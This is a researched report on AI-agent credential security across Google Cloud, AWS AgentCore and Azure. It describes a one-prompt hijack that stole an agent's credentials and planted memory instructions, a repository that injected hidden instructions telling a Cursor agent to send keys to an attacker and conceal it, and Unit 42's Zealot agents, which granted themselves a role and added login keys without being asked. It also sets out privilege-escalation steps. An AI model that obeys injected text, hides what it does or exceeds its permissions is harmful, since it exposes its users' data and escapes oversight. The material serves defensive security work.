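That separation exists only if the customer creates an account for each agent, because Google also lets many agents share one custom account. Google Cloud's guide to training and serving models gives a limit of 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, which a company with dozens of agents would exceed if the limit also applies to agents. Agent Runtime still needs the default account to fetch container images that customers build, and any agent whose developer specifies no account still runs under it.

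Google has since introduced a separate identity type for agents. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, each identity belongs to one agent and lasts only as long as the agent does. By default, it lets the agent write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes, but gives it no access to the customer's storage buckets. Google Cloud also says that nobody can impersonate an agent identity or create a long-lived key for it, so a thief cannot use either method to keep access after a stolen token expires. When an agent acts for a user, the logs show both the agent and the user, whereas a shared account's name doesn't identify which agent made a call.

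Google also binds the token to a certificate in the agent's runtime environment and rejects calls that use the token from anywhere else. If Unit 42's test agent had used such an identity, the researchers would have received an error when they tried the copied token outside that environment. Customers can turn this protection off, for example to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

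In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended the new identity for test environments only. The April 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still labelled it a preview, and IT Brief Australia reported its general release in July. Google now recommends it for agents on Agent Runtime, but developers have to request it, and agents otherwise use the old shared account.

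Binding the token, like a data perimeter, does not stop calls made from inside the agent, where only the identity's permissions limit the damage. Customers can undo much of that protection by granting a role to all agents in a project or an organisation at once, which Google allows. Google suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, and granting access to data agent by agent.

Customers can also write deny policies, which forbid particular actions, and boundaries, which confine agents to certain resources whatever their other permissions. These need checking too. A comment in Google Cloud's sample deny policy describes a ban on creating or deleting buckets, but the policy bans creating roles and deleting buckets, so an agent under it could still create a bucket if its role allowed that.

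A separate identity is also still a fixed permission list, so an invoice agent that occasionally corrects invoices can change them at any time.

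## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: one prompt, one role, many agents

Google's Agent Engine ran customers' agents under an account that Google had created. AWS's counterpart, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, runs each agent under a role that the customer can edit, in the customer's own account. Until September 2026, the default role gave each agent access to the others. Researchers found that one prompt to one public agent could give an attacker access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

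### How AgentCore runs an agent

A developer chooses a model, tools and instructions, and AgentCore sets up the computing power, memory and identity, according to Techzine's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore gets managed harness and CLI for AI agents*. Each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine, for up to eight hours, as Graham (2026) explains in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server*.

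The agent calls other AWS services using an execution role that the developer names during set-up. AgentCore obtains temporary credentials for this role and supplies them through a metadata service inside the microVM. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that this service has the same address as the one on ordinary AWS machines and behaves very similarly. AWS warns in *security credentials management* that any code or actor inside the microVM can collect the credentials from the service. AgentCore's code interpreter and the browser it provides for agents to control get credentials the same way if the developer gives them a role.

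The microVM isolates each session's programs from those of other sessions. It does not limit what the credentials can do, because calls made with them go to AWS APIs that serve all of the customer's agents. An agent in a well-isolated microVM can therefore still have a credential that gives access to other agents' data.

### What one prompt reached

The researchers work for Zenity Labs, whose parent company, Zenity, sells security for AgentCore agents. They began with an agent that was built on Strands, AWS's open-source framework, and had a tool for making web requests. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), they got the agent to query the metadata service and pass on its temporary credentials. AgentCore still accepted version 1 of the metadata service, so one plain request was enough, as it had been at Capital One. The Capital One intruder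 had needed a misconfigured firewall, but here the agent's tool was working as its developer intended. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) gives a customer support chatbot as an example of an agent that an outsider could have used.

The researchers then used the credentials outside the agent. According to SC Media, the default role let them list the account's other agents in that region, download their container images and inspect the source code, and read users' sessions and stored conversations. They could also run the other agents. Spcnet.it adds that they could read AWS's secret store and other agents' environment variables, which held keys and tokens for the company's other services.

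The role could also change other agents' memories. AgentCore agents save conversations and accumulated facts in a memory store and rely on them in later sessions. The researchers planted instructions in one agent's long-term memory that made it forward future conversations to a destination they controlled. The forwarding would have continued after the stolen credentials expired, so an operator cleaning up after such an attack has to inspect the memories as well as replace the credentials.

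Unit 42 independently reached a similar conclusion by examining AWS's starter toolkit, which creates an execution role automatically unless the developer supplies one. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes an attack between two agents that had roles of this kind. The first agent's role let it download the second's container image, where a file contained the identifier of the second's memory store. That identifier was the only barrier between the two agents' memories, and with it the first agent retrieved the second's conversation history in a single request. Mitigant adds that these calls are hard to detect because they look like legitimate activity.

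According to Spcnet.it, there is no sign that criminals used Zenity's method before AWS fixed it.

### Two repairs, seven months apart

Zenity reported the problem to AWS on 25 December 2025. By February 2026 AWS had protected AgentCore's metadata service by moving it to version 2. But the default role kept its excessive permissions for about seven more months, until September, according to SC Media. Zenity published its findings on 8 October at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto.

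The two repairs affect different agents. The table shows what an attacker could expect after taking over an agent with the default role.

| Period | The agent can only fetch web addresses | The agent can run code |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2026 | Gets the credentials and reaches the other agents | Gets the credentials and reaches the other agents |
| February to September 2026 | Should not get the credentials | Gets the credentials and reaches the other agents |
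| After September 2026 | Should not get the credentials | Gets the credentials, which reach much less |

The right-hand column applies to agents whose web tool can complete the token exchange. During the seven months, the safety of a company's internal agents therefore depended on the tools of its most exposed agent.

An attacker could steal usable credentials even from an agent with no web access. The sandbox in AgentCore's code interpreter may prevent code from reaching AWS's services, which makes a role's permissions look harmless, but Sonrai's researchers realised that the role's credentials would work normally outside the sandbox. BeyondTrust, a company that sells software for managing privileged access, had already found that data could leave the interpreter because its sandbox mode still allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. The Hacker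 News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) explains that an attacker could use these queries to send commands in and data out.

In September 2026 BeyondTrust also reported two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit that let attackers run commands in the sandboxes. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the isolation between virtual machines held, but the commands could still read the role's credentials, and the harm depended on the role's permissions. Version 2 gave no protection because the attacker's code was already running inside the sandbox.

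A narrow role alone would not have been enough either. If AWS had cut the permissions in December but left version 1 of the metadata service in place, any outsider could still have taken an agent's credentials with one prompt and used them from anywhere to do whatever that agent's job required. Credentials from a support agent might expose a few thousand tickets, but those from an agent that handles medical records would expose the records. The metadata service's protection matters most for agents that handle data this sensitive.

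Companies with older agents should check both settings. Spcnet.it describes version 2 as the default for new deployments, and a role that the toolkit created earlier may still have its old permissions because it belongs to the customer's account. According to Spcnet.it, the default role can no longer run other agents, read their private conversations or have unrestricted access to the secret store. Spcnet.it does not list downloading container images among the removed permissions, so that permission is worth checking separately.

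### Permission to run commands is permission to use the role

Zenity's attacker was an outsider with no AWS login. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examines what an employee, or someone with an employee's credentials, could do with a few AgentCore permissions. One permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, was enough to obtain the credentials of an agent's execution role. It lets the caller run a command with full administrator rights inside the agent's microVM. The command runs alongside the agent, so it doesn't pass through the model or the agent's safety filters.

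Suppose a contractor is given this permission to diagnose faults in a payroll agent. The contractor cannot read the payroll files, but the agent's role can. The contractor could run a command in the agent's environment, collect the role's credentials and use them to open the files. An auditor who read only the contractor's permission list would wrongly conclude that the contractor had no way to read them.

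On any cloud, anyone who can run commands in a workload or change its code can act as that workload. Shparaga and Hasson relied on this rule on Vertex AI, and it made line 5 of the support agent's role dangerous. To work out what a person can reach, an auditor has to start with that person's permissions, add those of every role whose workloads the person can run commands in or change, and repeat this for each added role until no new roles appear.

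BeyondTrust found that the rule also held for AgentCore's code interpreter and browser. An attacker can use an existing tool or agent, which takes few permissions but gives only the role already attached to it, or create a new one and choose its role. Creating one takes more permissions, including iam:PassRole, which AWS requires of anyone who assigns a role to a service. An employee who may pass any role to AgentCore can pick the most powerful role that AgentCore is allowed to use. Tenable's figures suggest that such a role often exists.

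BeyondTrust recommends limiting the command permission to an approved list of people and roles, and checking who may pass which roles. Policies that allow every AgentCore action, such as AWS's ready-made BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, include the command permission without naming it. Operators can also set an agent to accept only callers with a signed token from an identity provider, in which case AgentCore rejects BeyondTrust's calls. A code interpreter or browser that doesn't need AWS access can run without a role, which leaves no role credentials in its microVM to steal, but an agent must have a role.

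Detection needs some preparation because, by default, AWS's control-plane log records the creation of an agent but not the commands run inside it. Customers can turn on extra records that show who ran a command and when, but not the command itself. The text of each command is in a separate log, which AWS creates automatically for agents but not for code interpreters. No log shows what happened inside a browser session.

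### How to narrow an execution role

The default role was broad because its rules used asterisks, which match anything in a resource name. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* lists wildcard rules for memory stores, code interpreters, container images and running agents. The memory rule appears below, next to a replacement rule for a support agent.

| | Broad rule | Scoped replacement |
|---|---|---|
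| Actions | Read and add to memory | Read and add to memory |
| Resource | `arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:*:memory/*` | `arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:memory/support-agent-01` |
| In words | Any agent's memory store | The support agent's store, in one region of one account |
| What a thief gets | Every agent's conversations, and the means to plant false memories in all of them | The support agent's conversations, and the means to plant false memories there |

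The agent works as before, but the developer has to create the memory store before writing the rule and write a new rule for each new agent. Toolkits probably use wildcards to avoid this, since the same rule then works for every agent.

The replacement protects the other agents only if each has its own role. AgentCore can also run agents on machines in the customer's account. AWS warns that AgentCore does not isolate credentials between agents on the same machine in this setup, so any code on the machine can read the credentials of every agent there. AWS advises customers not to run agents that need different permissions in the same session.

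A developer in a hurry may not write careful rules for every agent, so an administrator can cap what a role can do by attaching a permissions boundary. The boundary is a second list of permissions that limits the role but grants nothing itself. If it omits the ability to change permissions, the role cannot change them even if a developer later adds that ability to the role's own list. An administrator can also require developers to attach the boundary to any role they create, which limits the damage a careless default can do.

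A session policy is an additional list of permissions that a program supplies when it requests temporary credentials for a role. It limits only those credentials and expires with them, which suits agents because their needs change from task to task. AWS also lets companies set service control policies, which apply to all roles in chosen accounts. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* gives one that bars every role except a named one from using a particular code interpreter.

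Leaving aside access that a resource's own policy grants, AWS allows a call only if it falls within all the lists that apply:

allowed = role policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy ∩ service control policy

The symbol ∩ means "and also in". An explicit denial in any of the lists overrides everything else. Suppose a support agent's role allows it to read two storage buckets, one for screenshots and one for invoices. Its boundary allows any storage call but no permission changes, and its session policy, for one ticket, allows reading the screenshots and changing permissions. If the company's service control policy allows all of this, the agent can only read the screenshots. The session policy omits the invoices, and it can't grant permission changes that the role and the boundary don't allow.

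A session policy restricts a compromised agent only if a service outside the agent requests the narrowed credentials and the agent's execution role doesn't already have the wider access. If the agent's own code makes the request, an attacker who controls that code can repeat it without the policy.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design along these lines that AWS proposed in August 2026. In AWS's example, sales and finance staff use the same agent. The agent's requests carry information about the employee asking, such as their department, and the database returns only that department's records. AWS's engineers conclude that prompt manipulation cannot get past these limits. That should hold for data that the database itself protects. For document collections, the filter is in the application layer, and AWS recommends separate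 collections with their own access rules for customers who need stricter isolation.

The design limits an attacker to one user's data, which may still be a great deal if the user is the finance director.

### Who is responsible for the default

AWS generally treats permissions as the customer's responsibility. On its security blog, AWS tells customers that an agent on AgentCore uses an execution role "that you configure when creating the runtime", and that the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does. According to Mitigant, AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as suitable for development and testing only. AWS took the same position on the DNS queries that BeyondTrust found in the interpreter's sandbox mode. According to The Hacker News, AWS received the report in September 2025, decided that the behaviour was intended, and told customers who needed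 complete isolation to run the interpreter in their own private network and filter its DNS traffic.

Unit 42 blames the toolkit's defaults and calls its automatic role a significant security risk. SecureW2, which sells security products, describes the problem as a default rather than a bug and notes that it has no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Companies commonly plan their fixes around that catalogue, so a weakness outside it is easy to miss.

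Most of the companies that publish these findings sell protection against the problems they report, and none has shown how many customers kept the default role in production. AWS markets AgentCore as a quick way to get an agent running. Techzine quotes a customer who can now test an idea in minutes instead of days, and requiring customers to list resources during set-up would make it slower.

The researchers have the better argument about the default role. A customer who accepts an automatic role has not decided that a public chatbot should read the finance agent's conversations, and may not know that it can. AWS removed much of that access in September, and owners can still grant it deliberately, so it was not essential to the service. Only people who read the documentation will see a note that a role is for testing, and a team can easily move a working prototype into production without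 changing its role.

AWS's case is stronger on the command permission. Administrators need to be able to inspect a running agent, and BeyondTrust itself notes that AWS advises against granting the permission to anyone who does not need it. Customers can also reasonably expect a policy called "full access" to include it. The DNS dispute falls between the two. AWS offered a stricter setting, but a customer who had chosen a sandbox with no network access would have had little reason to expect data to leave through DNS.

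AWS has since moved towards narrower access for agents. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs will need less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents at its annual conference a week later, which gives every agent and sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) a verifiable identity and its own credentials. Someone still has to decide what each agent may do, as with Google's agent identities.

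Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should also consider independent assurance. When one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent platform and the security controls, its customers need their own ways to test whether those controls work.

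## An AWS account taken over in under ten minutes with AI help, November 2025

BeyondTrust showed that anyone allowed to run commands inside an AgentCore agent can also use the agent's role. On 28 November 2025, an intruder used a version of the same rule against a real company on AWS, starting with a test user's keys and obtaining an administrator's keys about eight minutes later. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs the intrusion from the account's control-plane log. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, and they believe the intruder used a language model throughout.

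| Hours and minutes since the intruder took the keys | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0:06 | Tried to take on roles whose names suggested administrator rights |
| 0:08 | Changed the code of a small program and used it to get an administrator's keys |
| 0:11 | Created a new administrator |
| 0:58 to 1:51 | Called paid AI models 13 times |
| 1:00 | Created keys for two more users |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | Searched the secret store, file storage, databases and AI services |
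| 1:42 | Started a machine for AI training |
| 1:51 | Lost access |

### Test keys in a public bucket

The company had left the keys in storage buckets that anyone could open. The buckets held reference documents for an AI system that looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The intruder was searching for bucket names that followed the conventions of common AI tools, as these did.

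Leaks like this are common. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, which looks for exposed passwords and keys, found more than 9,000 active AWS key pairs in public places.

The keys belonged to an IAM user, a type of AWS identity whose keys work until someone revokes them. The user could view resources across most of the account and make limited use of Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It could also change functions, the small programs that AWS's Lambda service runs on demand. Each function acts under a role. None of the user's permissions explicitly covered creating users or granting rights. Brucato and Clark think the company probably created the user to automate its work with AI models.

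### How permission to change code became administrator rights

The intruder first used the read access to survey ten AWS services and the account's AI tools, then tried to take on roles with promising names. AWS refused the roles called admin and Administrator. Brucato and Clark say in their narrative that the intruder also failed with sysadmin and netadmin, but their timeline and list of sessions record successes. The intruder still needed another way to get administrator rights.

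It came from a function called EC2-init, whose role had those rights. The intruder replaced the function's code three times. The first version created keys for a user called adminGH, who was not an administrator despite the name. A later version created keys for an administrator called frick. The function returned the keys as its ordinary output, so the intruder did not need to send them to an outside server over a connection that a network monitor might have noticed.

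None of this required a software flaw. AWS checks whether a person may change a function when they change it, and what the function's role may do when the function runs. It does not compare the person's permissions with the role's at either point. The iam:PassRole requirement did not prevent the change because EC2-init already had its role and the intruder left it in place.

The test user's real reach was therefore much wider than its own list of permissions:

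reach(test user) = P(test user) ∪ P(EC2-init's role) ∪ P(frick)

Here P stands for the permissions of each identity, and ∪ means "together with". The company presumably considered only the first term when it set up the user. The second term already covered the whole account. The third added no permissions, but it gave the intruder keys that did not expire and could be used without running the function again.

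The same path is open to anyone who takes over an AI agent that deploys software, since deploying a program means replacing its code.

### Nineteen identities

Brucato and Clark count 19 AWS identities in the attack. These are five users and 14 role sessions, each of which AWS treats as a separate identity. The sessions used six roles, so the intruder gained access to 11 distinct roles and users. The intruder created new keys for four existing users and added a fifth, an administrator called backdoor-admin.

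Spreading the work across identities made the intruder harder to follow and remove. Revoking the test user's keys would have left every other identity working. The intruder also used a tool that changed the source address with each request, which defeats an alert triggered by many suspicious calls from one address.

The intruder tried to move from the company's account into the others in its AWS organisation. Attempts to take on a default administrator role in the organisation's main account failed because AWS creates that role only in member accounts.

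As backdoor-admin, the intruder copied secrets, configuration values, logs, function code and internal files. The intruder also read the findings of the AWS tool that reports excessive and unused access. Defenders use those findings to decide which access to remove, but an intruder can use them just as well to look for further access.

### Paid models and a GPU machine

The intruder checked whether the account kept records of calls to AI models, and it did not. The intruder then called nine models, including Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and accepted a supplier's terms on the company's behalf where a model required it.

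This use of other people's model accounts is called LLMjacking. The thirteen calls probably cost the company little, but Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google has seen cases with fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day and total losses of up to $1 million.

The intruder then tried five times to start one of AWS's most powerful GPU machines, which companies use to train AI models, but AWS had none available. The intruder did start a less powerful machine at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes, which cost about $3. Brucato and Clark could not tell whether the intruder meant to train a model or resell the computing time.

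Some of the scripts the intruder stored in the company's buckets would have let the intruder keep access after the stolen keys stopped working. One would have set up a GPU machine the intruder could control over the web without AWS credentials. Another would have deployed a function that issued new keys for AI models to anyone who opened its web address. The intruder lost access before deploying that function.

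### The signs of a language model

Several details suggest that the intruder used AI. The training script tried to download code from a repository under Anthropic's name that does not exist. Models often invent plausible names, and a person who had tested the script would have noticed the error. The intruder also tried to enter accounts that did not belong to the organisation, including one whose number had digits in ascending order and another in descending order. One session was named "claude-session". The function's code had comments in Serbian, handled errors thoroughly and appeared within minutes.

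Some of these signs have other explanations. AWS's documentation uses the ascending number as a sample, so a person could have copied an example and left the number in. An intruder with prepared scripts could also move quickly. The invented repository is harder to explain without a model, and together the signs make it very likely that a model wrote at least some of the code.

They are weaker evidence for Brucato and Clark's further suggestion that a model made decisions during the attack. The three versions of the function show that a person or a model was adapting to results, but a person asking a chatbot for corrections would have left much the same log. Brucato and Clark also expect invented names to become rarer as models improve, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

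### AWS's reply and the controls that were missing

AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the compromise came from misconfigured storage buckets, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. AWS advised customers to keep buckets private, grant only the access needed, manage credentials securely and turn on its monitoring service, GuardDuty.

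This reply is fair about responsibility. In the AgentCore case, AWS had supplied the excessive role, but here the customer published the keys and gave a function administrator rights. However, the reply focuses mostly on the bucket, and making it private would have blocked only one way of getting the keys. Anyone who obtained the test user's keys another way, such as from a developer's laptop, could have followed the same steps.

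Several changes at later steps of the attack would have stopped or slowed the intruder. The company could have allowed the test user to change only the functions it worked with, by naming them in its permissions, the same way an AgentCore role is narrowed. It could also have given EC2-init a role with fewer permissions. The function's name suggests that it prepared virtual machines, which does not require creating keys for administrators. If the user had been given temporary credentials instead of permanent keys, they would probably have expired before anyone found them.

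Datadog recommends an organisation-wide ban on creating access keys. Such a ban would have applied even to EC2-init's role, because the account was a member of an organisation. It would have stopped the intruder from creating keys for frick, but the intruder could still have used the role's other rights through the function.

Brucato and Clark also recommend keeping fixed versions of each function, so that code changes do not reach the version customers use. This protects the company's service and leaves a record, but it would probably not have protected the role, since the intruder could have run the altered version directly.

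Most security teams can't read an alert and act on it in eight minutes, so only an automatic response could have prevented the escalation. A slower response would still have helped, because most of the searching began about an hour after the intruder became an administrator.

### How many functions have more access than they need

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured how often developers give Lambda functions more permissions than they use. They collected public GitHub projects that used the Serverless Framework, a deployment tool whose configuration file can list a program's permissions beside its code. "Serverless" describes services such as Lambda, where the customer does not manage the machines. After removing projects they could not analyse, they had 789 applications containing 1,293 functions.

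Their program, PrivLess, works through each application in four steps:

1. It reads the source code, without running it, and finds every call that each function makes to AWS.
2. It looks up the permission that each call requires, in a reference that the researchers built from AWS's software and documentation.
3. It adds back some of the developer's permissions that the code analysis could plausibly have missed.
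4. It subtracts the result from what the developer granted. Whatever remains is excess.

One of their examples is an application with five functions that share a database table. The developer gave all five the same six permissions, but each function makes only one kind of call. The function that lists the records can also delete them. In total, the developer granted 30 permissions where five would have been enough.

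PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%. In total, developers had granted 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta conclude that 99.65% could be removed. That figure mostly reflects the 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions. They account for about 98% of all the permissions granted, because a single asterisk can stand for hundreds or thousands of permissions. Applications without a wildcard had about 15 on average. The median application, which had nine permissions and needed one, gives a better idea of an ordinary project.

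Two results are directly relevant to the November intrusion. In 88.6% of the applications, all the functions shared a single list of permissions, so anyone who altered one function would gain the access granted to all of them. Ninety-three applications had permissions that could help an intruder gain more rights, but only 19 needed them. The researchers include permission to change Lambda code in this group. The paper gives the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%. The researchers sorted permissions by keywords in their names, so the count is approximate.

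Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the smaller lists on five applications, one of which would not deploy. Only one function broke because of a missing permission, after PrivLess missed a call that passed through another developer's library. Deployment problems prevented them from testing all the others on AWS itself. The sample also includes only public projects, some of them starter templates, so companies' own applications may be better or worse.

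PrivLess measures only how far a function's role exceeds its needs. A company still has to find out who can change the function's code.

### What automated attackers have done since

In April 2026 Unit 42 published Zealot, an experiment that tested whether a group of AI agents could attack a cloud without a person directing each step. A supervising agent kept the full record of the group's findings and instructed three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. Each specialist saw only its own instructions. The researchers placed the system on a machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment, where they had planted weaknesses, and told it in a short prompt to steal sensitive data from BigQuery.

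The network agent found a web application on a neighbouring network. The application agent used an SSRF flaw in it to get a service account's token from the metadata service. With the token, the cloud agent listed the datasets and chose one labelled "production", but Google Cloud denied it access to the data. The agent then created a storage bucket and exported a table into it, which the account was allowed to do. It could not read the new bucket either, so it gave itself the missing role.

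Zealot therefore reached the control plane. Like the intruder in November, it got around a refusal by combining permissions the account had. That last step would have failed if the role had lacked the right to change access to its own buckets. Without being asked, Zealot also added its own login keys to a machine to keep access.

Unit 42 knew that its test environment contained a complete path to the data, and people had to step in when agents got stuck on irrelevant targets. Heath Renfrow of the security company Fenix24 told SC Media that the experiment was valuable but did not demonstrate autonomous AI hacking in the wild.

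By then, criminals were using similar systems to collect credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Google reported in September. An intruder broke into an organisation's cloud in the second quarter of 2026 and used an AI coding chatbot to build a group of agents there. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses as they went. The campaign took less than six hours from planning to theft and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The traffic came from legitimate addresses because the agents ran in the victim's cloud.

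Google also found a separate server with a system for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. In both cases, Google described the agents' work as collecting keys. The keys could give access to many control planes, but Google did not report agents using them to gain that access.

In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous operation against real targets. By November it had found one, according to Rediff. The system, called exploit_agent, compared software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed it. Google reported break-ins to web servers, with no sign that the system moved on to a cloud's management interfaces.

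The campaign that Amazon reported in November 2026 also mainly targeted keys. From 3 October to 5 November, Amazon's decoy servers captured requests from attackers' agents built on Artex, an open-source security testing tool. The decoys imitated services that give access to language models, and the requests contained the agents' working notes. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, including LiteLLM, stole the keys stored there, and checked that they worked. The keys then went into a shared pool used to pay for the models running the agents. Amazon linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected to China.

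The notes listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not confirm every theft they described. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that the agents tried to reach cloud metadata services through SSRF flaws, the route the Capital One intruder took into the control plane. Amazon did not report that any of these attempts succeeded.

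Other attackers using the same family of tools went further. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes findings by the security company Arctic Wolf about AntiFox, a modified version of Artex. In some attacks, intruders with valid AWS credentials used AntiFox to map accounts, permissions, databases and storage. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports that the intruders read production secrets even though AWS had refused some of their other calls. The credentials had limited permissions, but those permissions still allowed access to the secrets. Amazon again answered that its services had worked as designed, and advised customers to keep long-term keys out of application settings.

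In December 2026, AWS presented another case, in which an attacker obtained fake cloud credentials from a tool on a decoy server. AWS has moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the attacker identified the tool in 348 milliseconds, later asked for a key to Bedrock, and tried five ways of taking data out. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that it tested the credentials within ten seconds and then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including mapping the decoy's storage buckets and users. The November 2025 intruder took six minutes to survey the account and try the first roles.

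## Credentials stolen in 86 seconds, and what short-lived tokens can do

The November 2025 intruder started with long-lived keys. How much temporary credentials help against such an intruder depends on how fast the intruder works and how quickly defenders respond. Two accounts from 2026 describe credential thefts that took less than two minutes.

### A malicious package in an inference pod

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026), by two Microsoft security researchers, describes a breach on AKS, Azure's managed Kubernetes service. A malicious package got into an inference pod, which runs a trained AI model and answers requests to it. Within 86 seconds, credentials had left the cluster. The attacker used no catalogued software flaw and did not break out of the container.

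They present this as a real breach, which they reconstructed from AKS activity records, but they name no victim or date and don't say what the thief did with the credentials. The case is therefore evidence of how quickly such a theft can happen, but not of how much damage it does.

The theft looked like normal activity. Programs in inference pods often install packages while running, so security teams have learned to ignore these installations. Legitimate software in these pods also requests credentials from Azure's metadata service, and a malicious request uses the same address and headers.

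One inference pod can hold a service account token for the cluster, credentials for the company's software build and release system, and access to Azure's control plane through a managed identity (Azure's equivalent of a role). These credentials may expire at very different times, so defenders have to plan for the one that lasts longest.

Removing the attacker can also be hard. Pods that use GPUs often have wide privileges on their node, so malicious code may spread to the node and survive the pod's deletion. Sharma and Sedai also describe attackers using a compromised identity in the release system to replace a model file, which the system then delivers as usual. A new pod would load the same file, so the malicious code could come back. Almost none of the production systems they analysed scanned model files before loading them.

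They also report that 51% of the workload identities observed in production were completely inactive. A short token lifetime doesn't make an unused identity safe, because a thief can request a new token for it. Deleting the identity prevents this and should disrupt very little.

### The poisoned coding test

*The Take-Home Test* (2026), from the cloud security company Mitiga, also describes a real incident but doesn't name the victim. The "test" is a programming exercise of the kind employers give job applicants.

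A fake recruitment exercise gave a developer access to a private code repository that looked ordinary and contained no malware. The attacker hid instructions in files that AI coding agents read for guidance about a project. The developer opened the repository in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and asked the agent how to run the project. The agent was in a mode that let it run command-line commands without asking for approval. In one of the hidden instructions, the attacker told the agent not to mention what it was doing.

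| Minutes and seconds after the question | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Read the planted instructions |
| 0:29 | Read a long-lived AWS key from a file on the developer's computer |
| 0:42 | Looked up which AWS account and identity the key belonged to |
| 0:58 | Listed the Kubernetes clusters the developer could connect to |
| 1:09 | Read the records of the company's cloud infrastructure |
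| 1:30 | Searched the code for more secrets |
| 1:51 | Sent everything to the attacker |

The agent sent the data through an outside tool configured in the repository. The tool's description included a request for the credentials, supposedly to check the developer's setup, and agents tend to treat such descriptions as reliable guidance. The developer's security software raised no alert because developers run the same commands every day.

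The lasting harm came from the AWS key, which belonged to the company's build and release system. Cleaning the developer's computer could not disable the key, and the thief could use it from anywhere. Mitiga lists possible next steps, such as creating new users or altering the release system, but these depend on the key's permissions, and Mitiga does not report that any of them happened.

Mitiga recommends replacing such keys with short-lived credentials, opening strangers' code only in isolated environments, and requiring approval before an agent uses powerful tools. A short-lived credential would have given the thief access for hours instead of indefinitely, but it would not have stopped the agent from sending the credential. The tool could also influence every later session that loaded it, so a developer who kept working on the exercise might have sent the thief a new credential each day.

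### How long tokens last

The AWS limits below come from AWS's *Methods to assume a role* and its comparison of temporary credentials. The Google limits come from Google Cloud's list of token types, and the Azure limits come from Microsoft's guide to token lifetimes and its *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. The Kubernetes minimum and default come from the Kubernetes client documentation.

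| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, a role that a program requests | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, set for each role |
| AWS, a session made from a user's long-lived key | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Google Cloud, service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the organisation allows more than one |
| Azure, ordinary access token | 10 minutes | Usually 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | One day, or up to 28 hours with continuous checks |
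| Azure, managed identity token | Customer cannot set it | Azure keeps tokens for about 24 hours | Customer cannot set it |
| Kubernetes, pod token | 10 minutes | 1 hour | Up to a year for tokens mounted automatically |

AWS also limits a credential to one hour when a program uses one role to assume another. However, the maximum duration an administrator sets on a role does not apply to the credentials AWS gives its virtual machines, so setting it to one hour does not make an agent's credentials on those machines expire sooner. Azure customers can't shorten the lifetime of managed identity tokens either.

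The one-year figure for Kubernetes comes from a setting that eased the move away from older tokens, which never expired. The setting is on by default, according to the security company Trend Micro and the documentation for Gardener, a system for managing Kubernetes clusters. Trend Micro warns that it also overrides other limits on token lifetime. Kubernetes still replaces the token in the pod about every hour, but a stolen copy of an old token can keep working for as long as the pod exists, up to a year. The shorter limit applies only if an operator turns the setting off.

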